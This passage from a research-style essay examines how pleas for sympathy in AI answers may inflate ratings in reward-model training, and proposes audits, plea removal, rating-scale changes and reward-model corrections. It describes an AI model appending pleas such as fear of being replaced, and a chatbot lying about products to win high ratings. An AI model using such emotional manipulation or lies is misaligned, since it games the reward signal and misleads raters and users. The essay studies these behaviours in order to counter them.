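4. If the passage describes the author's own distress, report that separately and leave it out of the score.

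A reply about a funeral would be only a checklist without its words of comfort, so the comfort earns credit. A charity letter is weaker without a child's story, but a rater should give credit for the story only if the child and the need are real. When an assistant correctly answers a sum with 34 and adds a plea for sympathy, the plea should earn no credit because it doesn't improve the answer.

A sentence can contain both a useful warning and an irrelevant feeling, as in "I'm not sure I multiplied that correctly, and it's making me anxious." The rater should give credit for the warning and put the feeling in the separate report.

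## Which rating methods could resist sympathy bait?

The most direct defence is to remove irrelevant pleas from answers before raters see them. Companies could also change the rating scale, ask for ratings later, warn raters, correct the reward model afterwards or use AI judges. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on human raters who read pleas. Most of the evidence is about inflated scores for freelancers, misleading shopping advice, flattery and vague writing, so a company should start by measuring whether pleas affect its own raters.

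### A matched-pair audit

In an audit, raters choose between paired answers that are meant to differ only in whether they include a plea for sympathy, and researchers count how often raters choose the one with the plea. Keeping everything else the same is hard. A language model that rewrites an answer to add a plea may also tidy the grammar or drop a detail, and raters may respond to those changes instead.

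Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how reward models and AI judges respond to five other features, including flattery and vagueness. A model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both.

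A plea also makes an answer longer, which can affect ratings by itself. Chun and Elkins (2026) controlled for length in *The Paradox of Robustness*, a study of AI models as decision-makers. In one of their cases, someone applies to refinance a mortgage with a credit score of 672, just below the required 680. One version adds a story of hardship, and another adds a passage of nearly the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. A third tests whether the model responds to relevant facts by raising the score to 700, which should change the decision.

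An audit of the answer about the seasons could follow the same plan. One version would end with the plea, another would end with an equally long but pointless sentence, and a third would correct the error about July. Raters who judge substance should have no preference between the first two and should prefer the third to both.

The two answers in each pair should appear in random order, and different people should judge correctness and overall preference. If a plea for sympathy raises only overall preference, raters have probably seen the error and forgiven it. If it also raises correctness scores, it has changed what they notice, and telling them to concentrate on the facts may not be enough. Some pairs should contain emotion that belongs in the answer, such as words of comfort in a reply about a funeral, to check that the method doesn't make raters indifferent to it.

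The number of comparisons depends on how small a bias the company wants to detect. If raters choose the plea a share $p$ of the time, telling that share from 50% takes about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

comparisons. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.95 and the bottom is 0.0025, so $n$ is about 780.

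This assumes that every comparison is independent, which is false if the same people judge many pairs. A rater who dislikes one plea will probably dislike the next. If each rater judges $m$ pairs and any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of $\rho$, the audit needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many comparisons. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, it needs nearly twice as many.

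| Win rate of the plea | Score gap | Independent comparisons | Comparisons with 20 per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 | 380 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 | 1,500 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 | 9,600 |

At two minutes each, 1,500 comparisons would take 50 hours of work, a small expense for a company that trains language models. The preference in the 52% case is harder to detect, but it could still matter. In the idealised model of training, a score gap of 0.08 at an optimisation pressure of 30 would raise pleas from 1% of answers to 10%. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgments on 100 pairs per feature, enough to reveal a strong preference but far too few to reveal one this small.

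The main weakness of matched pairs is that raters may guess what the test is about. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people's preference for jargon was weaker in matched pairs than in ordinary training data, perhaps because isolating the jargon made it more noticeable. A company could hide its test pairs among ordinary ones, or show each rater only one version and compare average scores. The second design hides the plea's purpose better but needs more raters. If a plea had the same effect as the average guilt appeal, 0.19 standard deviations, detecting it would take about 435 raters in each group.

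### Removing the plea before rating

Before raters see an answer, a program could find sentences about the author's own effort, fears or hardship and delete those that don't help the reader. The two answers in the opening matched pair would then be identical.

Using a program to remove pleas for sympathy is inexpensive, but it may miss subtle ones. Similarly, filtering in experiments by Williams and colleagues sometimes left a subtler behaviour behind. The program could also delete useful information. In "I wrote this with a migraine and never checked the July date", it should remove only the mention of the migraine, because the rest warns the reader that the date is unchecked.

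The developer must also decide which text to train the reward model on. A reward model trained only on cleaned answers has no examples of pleas, so nobody can be sure how it will score one that turns up later. It seems safer to train on the original text, using the ratings given to the cleaned version. Pleas would then appear in both winning and losing answers, so training would do little to make the model score them up or down.

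This reasoning is untested, and it assumes pleas are equally common in good and bad answers. If pleas appear mostly in bad answers, they will predict low ratings, and the reward model may learn to penalize them even though no rater saw one.

### Judging substance before tone

Raters could record whether each answer is correct before saying which one they prefer. In an experiment by Lupoli and colleagues, compassion led people to give gentler feedback on an essay whose faults they had already noticed. Scoring substance first might therefore preserve the harsher judgment.

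But separate scores may not be independent. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found signs that people's ratings of specific errors can be biased too. It proposes that confident wording makes a claim seem truer and complex language makes its author seem knowledgeable. A plea might have the opposite effect, since an anxious author can seem unreliable. Either way, it is safer for one person to check the facts on a copy with the plea removed and another to judge the tone, although this roughly doubles the cost of each rating.

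How a company collects comparisons may also matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* measured whether people preferred the more validating of two answers. In the HH-RLHF dataset, where crowdworkers played the part of users, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of 18,060 pairs and less validating in 24.9%. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters often preferred the less validating answer.

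The paper attributes the contrast partly to differences in how the datasets were made. The comparison shows that raters don't always favour emotional support. It can't show which instructions would stop them rewarding a plea, because the datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and models, and because validation is warmth or agreement directed at the user rather than a plea.

### Words in place of stars

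The best evidence that changing the rating form can reduce inflated scores comes from a randomised experiment on the freelance labour market where Filippas and colleagues had documented the rise in scores. Garg and Johari (2019) analysed the experiment in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*. For 90 days in 2018, most clients who closed a job saw one extra, optional question about the freelancer. Some gave a number from 0 to 5, while others chose from six descriptions. More than 66,000 clients submitted feedback.

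| Question | Highest answer | Average, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating in numbers | 5 | 4.59 |
| Comparison with other freelancers | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
| The same comparison, with a note that the answer won't affect the freelancer's score | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.78 |
| Overall rating in adjectives | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Comparison with expectations | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |

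Clients gave the highest possible rating 80.6% of the time on the numeric scale, but at most 35.8% of the time on any descriptive scale. Each descriptive scale had two negative options, one neutral and three positive, so clients could be kind to a decent freelancer without choosing the top answer.

Garg and Johari think the descriptions work by making inflation feel dishonest. Many clients now use five stars to mean "fine", so giving five stars for mediocre work doesn't feel like lying. Calling a mediocre freelancer the best they have ever hired is harder to justify. In the model by Filippas and colleagues, the descriptions would raise $b$, the benefit of telling the truth, so it would take more pity to make a client inflate a rating.

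A lower average doesn't prove that a scale is more informative, because "Above Average" and 4 out of 5 mean different things. Garg and Johari therefore checked whether clients hired the same person again. Clients who had called a freelancer the best they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire them during the experiment, compared with 1.18 times for clients who had given a top numeric score.

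Telling clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score made no significant difference. This is a little surprising if fear of harming someone keeps scores high, but the question appeared among private ones, so clients may already have thought it harmless. Telling annotators that a low score hurts nobody might also make little difference.

None of this evidence tests how raters respond to a plea for sympathy, and annotators also give many more ratings than clients hiring freelancers do. Clients in the experiment rated a few freelancers each, and average scores didn't rise over the 90 days. But among clients who gave at least ten ratings, scores rose slowly, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. A professional annotator could reach 100 ratings within days, so a company would have to keep checking whether the descriptions still meant the same thing to its annotators.

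For factual answers, the options could describe errors instead of excellence. The answer about the seasons would fit "The main explanation is right, but one claim is false." A rater who pitied the author would have to deny an error to give it a higher score. Descriptions help less when raters choose between two answers of equal quality, because either choice is honest. Those comparisons need a "no real difference" option, and the company has to keep the ties in its data.

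### Asking again later

A delayed rating lets people judge an answer after they have seen its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot had the details of three products, but the user had to ask about them. For example, a user might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it.

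The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. Its satisfaction ratings rose during training, but users made worse purchases. In one example about choosing a television, it falsely said that two of the options had 8K resolution. The researchers trained a second chatbot on ratings given after the evaluator had learned whether the purchase met the user's needs. This chatbot admitted that none of the televisions was suitable. A language model played the evaluator in training and simulated the outcomes, so no real purchases were needed.

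Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants made a decision and rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
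| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The theory behind the method applies less well to sympathy bait than to lies. An immediate rating depends partly on what people expect to happen, and a chatbot can raise their expectations by lying. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so lying about a product no longer improves the rating. A plea for sympathy affects how people feel about the author instead of what they expect, so it may still influence their ratings after they know the outcome.

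Delaying ratings might reduce the effect of pleas. In the review by Peng and colleagues, the effect of guilt appeals had disappeared after more than a week. A person who rates an answer's usefulness a week later, without rereading it, may remember whether it worked but forget the plea that came with it. Nobody seems to have tested this. Few users press a thumbs-up even at the time, and fewer would probably answer a question about an old conversation.

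Hindsight also fails when people never discover the mistake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted against their own values. When users had acted on Claude's help, for instance by sending a message it drafted, they often regretted it, and the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below the average for all conversations. But it was above average when users had come to believe something false, apparently because many hadn't noticed.

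Users chose whether to give these ratings, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different answer. Still, the problem clearly applies to the answer about the seasons. Someone who reads that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July may believe it for years. A delayed rating of that answer would be useful only if someone first told the rater about the error.

### Warnings, breaks and consistency checks

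Telling raters to ignore pleas is the easiest method, but people find it hard to disregard things on request. Chun and Elkins cite a review of 48 studies in which a judge told jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. They report that the evidence still had an effect of roughly 0.30 to 0.45 on Cohen's $h$, a measure of the difference between two proportions. That would raise a conviction rate from 50% to between 65% and 72%.

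A plea may be easier to ignore than inadmissible evidence. Jurors may have a good reason for wanting to use such evidence, since it can be true and relevant to whether someone is guilty, whereas a plea has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. Small and colleagues found that a short lesson about sympathy reduced donations to an identified child, but the original effect has since failed to replicate. A warning could also make raters too strict, so that they mark down a kind reply to someone who is grieving.

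Breaks and rotation are meant to keep raters from becoming exhausted or distressed. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that moving people between tasks could also spread a problem. If someone labels abusive material in the morning and compares chatbot answers in the afternoon, the strain of the first task might affect their judgments in the second.

A company could test whether breaks help by assigning them at random and placing matched pairs before and after them. If tired raters favour pleas more, the gap should shrink after a rest. Breaks would be worth having for the raters' sake even if the gap didn't shrink.

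Another common idea is to check whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments. This can catch careless raters, but it would miss a rater who always rewards pleas, because that rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters could change the majority's verdict on many prompts, so a company should run the matched-pair audit before and after removing any raters.

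### Correcting the reward model

Careful ratings don't guarantee an unbiased reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's choices with those of four reward models. In the matched pairs used to test length, longer answers were slightly less popular with people (a correlation of −0.09), but the reward models strongly favoured them (0.67). A reward model could similarly favour pleas for sympathy more than its raters did.

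One remedy is to estimate the effect of pleas in a regression, as Arena did for tone, and subtract it. This takes little work if someone has already labelled the pleas, but the estimate can include the effects of other differences between the answers. Like the penalty derived by Shapira and colleagues, this method also doesn't correct for pleas that nobody has recognised.

Training on contrasting examples is meant to change what the reward model has learned. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it separately against five unwanted features, which were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, they started with ordinary comparisons in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, then trained the reward model to prefer the original winner to the altered loser.

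They measured success by miscalibration, the share of matched pairs on which the reward model's choice differed from that of most human judges. The extra training reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed the models' scores on a standard test. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the extra training, the reward models had chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, so training them to score such answers lower moved their choices further from people's.

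A reward model should score two answers equally when they differ only in an irrelevant plea. Agreement with human judges is also the wrong target for sympathy bait, because if people favor answers with pleas, a perfectly calibrated reward model will score those answers higher.

Labelling some training pairs as ties can help teach a reward model to disregard irrelevant differences between answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) made some pairs in which one answer was better in a way that matters, such as accuracy. In other pairs, they attached two answers to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie because neither was useful. Together, these pairs taught the reward model to respond to quality, and the researchers didn't have to list in advance the differences it should disregard. Average accuracy on the standard test rose by up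 to 5.4%.

For pleas, a developer could simply label matched pairs as ties. Suppose a plea wins 55% of the ordinary comparisons in which only one answer has it, a score gap of 0.20, and the developer adds contrasting pairs. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, and everything else is equal, the Bradley–Terry model gives these gaps:

| Pairs added per ordinary pair | Gap if the added pairs are ties | Gap if the plain answer always wins |
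|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.97 |
| 9 | 0.02 | −2.8 |

Ties reduce the bias slowly and can't reverse it. Marking the plain answer as better reduces it much faster, but if a developer adds too many such pairs, the reward model will penalize pleas heavily. The language model might then learn to hide any sign of distress. Ties therefore seem better when the aim is for pleas to make no difference, although a real reward model also learns from other answers and won't match these figures exactly.

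### Could AI judges do better?

An AI judge costs little per comparison and doesn't get tired. But it learned from human writing and often from human ratings, so it may have learned to react to pleas as people do. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive framing can sway AI judges, though appeals to pity were among the weaker forms.

AI judges often show other biases more strongly than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75–85% of matched pairs, compared with about 50% for humans. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including sensitivity to sentiment, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several.

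Asking a judge to explain its verdict is a poor way to check whether sympathy affected it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), irrelevant labels about the date or source of an answer changed AI judges' verdicts, but the judges hardly ever mentioned the labels in their written reasons. A company that searched such explanations for words like "sympathy" could wrongly conclude that pleas had no effect. Matched pairs avoid this problem because they compare verdicts and don't rely on explanations.

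Chun and Elkins asked eight models to make decisions in healthcare, finance and education using explicit rules, then added emotional stories that were irrelevant under those rules. The stories had almost no effect on the decisions (Cohen's $h$ = 0.003). If half of applicants would normally succeed, an effect of that size would change the success rate by about 0.15 percentage points.

The result held when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore the stories. In another set of immigration cases, the shift was larger but still small, at 0.8 percentage points. The models usually responded correctly when a relevant fact changed, so they weren't giving fixed answers.

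Applicants' hardship is fairly close to sympathy bait, since it concerns the person whose case the model is judging. But the models were applying rules to facts such as a credit score, which is much more clear-cut than deciding which of two essays is better. Chun and Elkins estimate that the effect is about 100 times smaller in models than in people, but their human figures come from earlier studies of different tasks. Their result suggests using AI judges to check specific requirements, such as whether every factual claim is true, instead of asking them which answer they prefer.

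Recent studies give mixed evidence on whether a prompt's emotional tone affects models in general. In *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), people asked GPT-4o to improve a company's public statement while expressing an assigned emotion. Raters who didn't know the assigned emotion scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.70 when people praised the model, 3.53 when they expressed anger and 2.84 when they stayed neutral. When they blamed the model and told it to feel ashamed, the average was 3.32, which wasn't significantly different from neutral.

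The people expressing emotion may also have given more useful instructions, so the emotion might not explain the whole difference. The researchers excluded 64 of their 200 participants for not following the writing task's instructions.

In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy changed by about 2% at most. Insecurity, the emotion most like a plea, changed it by at most 0.03%. The researchers tested only one model and ran no significance tests, so even the larger differences could be due to chance.

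In both studies, the emotion came from the user, and the model was doing a task, not judging someone else's work. The studies show that emotional wording sometimes changes what a model writes, but not whether an AI judge would favour an answer that contains a plea. A company can test this by running its judge on the same matched pairs it gives its human raters, which costs very little.

### One protocol for the answer about the seasons

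These methods can be combined because they act at different stages. Here is a possible combined protocol for the two answers about the seasons.

1. A program moves "I tried really hard on this. If my ratings stay low, I'm afraid they'll replace me" into a separate report and leaves the explanation. A person checks a sample of what the program removes, in case it takes out warnings or words of comfort that the user needed.
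2. One rater, with help from an AI judge that checks individual claims, assesses the facts on a descriptive scale. Both answers get "The main explanation is right, but one claim is false."
3. A different rater compares the cleaned answers in random order and can choose "no real difference". Here the two texts are now identical, so the program can record a tie without asking anyone.
4. The company hides some matched pairs with their pleas intact among the ordinary comparisons. In a collection of 50,000 comparisons, 1,500 such pairs would be 3% of the total. Mild and heavy-handed pleas get separate results, which means more pairs if each result has to detect a 55% win rate.
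5. A week later, some users learn that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January and say how useful the answer was. They don't see the plea again.
6. The reward model trains on the original texts with the ratings of the cleaned versions, plus matched pairs labelled as ties. The developer then tests it on new matched pairs, where the average score gap should be close to zero.
7. After training, the developer counts pleas in the language model's answers, including its answers to lonely or distressed users.

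The plea would not raise the answer's score at any stage, and the error about July would still lower it. A reply to someone planning a funeral would go through the same steps and keep its words of comfort.

Descriptive scales have the strongest support, from a large randomised experiment, but its participants rated freelancers. Delayed ratings have worked for shopping advice, and contrasting examples have worked against vagueness and jargon but not sycophancy. Neither removing pleas before rating nor attaching the resulting ratings to the original text has been tested directly. Nobody has tried combining all these methods, and they could interfere with one another. For example, if the program removes nearly every plea, the few left in the hidden test pairs will look strange, and raters may not react to them as they would in ordinary work.
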